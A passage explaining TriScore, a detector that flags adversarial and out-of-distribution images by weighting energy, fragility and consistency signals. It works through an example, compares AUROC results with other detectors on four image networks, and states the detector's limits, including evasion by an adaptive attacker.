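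TriScore then puts each signal on a common scale by subtracting its mean on familiar validation images and dividing by its standard deviation. It gives more weight to any signal that is unusually high for the image. Each weight is proportional to exp(e/0.6), where e is the amount by which the signal exceeds its limit, or zero if it doesn't. The limit is the 90th percentile of the signal's values on familiar images for energy, and the 70th for the other two.

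If the signals are Gaussian, these limits are about 1.28 and 0.52. Suppose an image scores 0.5 for energy, 2.5 for fragility and 0.4 for consistency. Only fragility exceeds its limit, by 1.98, so it gets 93% of the weight and the final score is 2.36. A plain average would dilute the high fragility score and give only 1.13. No step requires OOD or adversarial images.

Gursoy and Mansard tested the detector on ImageNet with ten standard attacks and four networks. They compared it with 15 other post-hoc detectors, five of which appear in the table. The table's values are mean AUROCs for separating manipulated from ordinary images.

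| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.6% | 61.4% | 58.4% | 60.0% |
| ODIN | 47.8% | 63.9% | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| Energy | 54.6% | 70.3% | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| GEN | 55.5% | 70.2% | 62.0% | 65.4% |
| PRO | 60.4% | 71.1% | 59.4% | 63.2% |
| TriScore | 62.1% | 72.0% | 63.1% | 65.9% |

TriScore has the highest AUROC on every network, but it leads the best competitor by only 0.5 to 1.7 points, and Gursoy and Mansard advise caution about margins of one or two points. Its more convincing advantage is that it never falls below 62%, while every other detector does on at least one network. But when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the manipulated images, TriScore also flags between 71% and 89% of the ordinary ones, which is too many for practical use.

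The detector is average on ordinary OOD images. Its mean AUROC over the four networks is 82.7%, lower than seven of the 15 competitors, the best of which reaches 87.1%. It also needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes per image. On the ResNet-50, the fragility score alone did better against attacks than the full combination.

The attacks in these tests targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about TriScore can also try to keep its three signals within their normal range, and Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore does not withstand such an attack. Images that they altered to get past TriScore often got past the MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score too, even though the changes were not aimed at those detectors. The two suggest making the weighting random or non-differentiable, so that an attacker has no clear gradient to follow, but leave this for future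 work.
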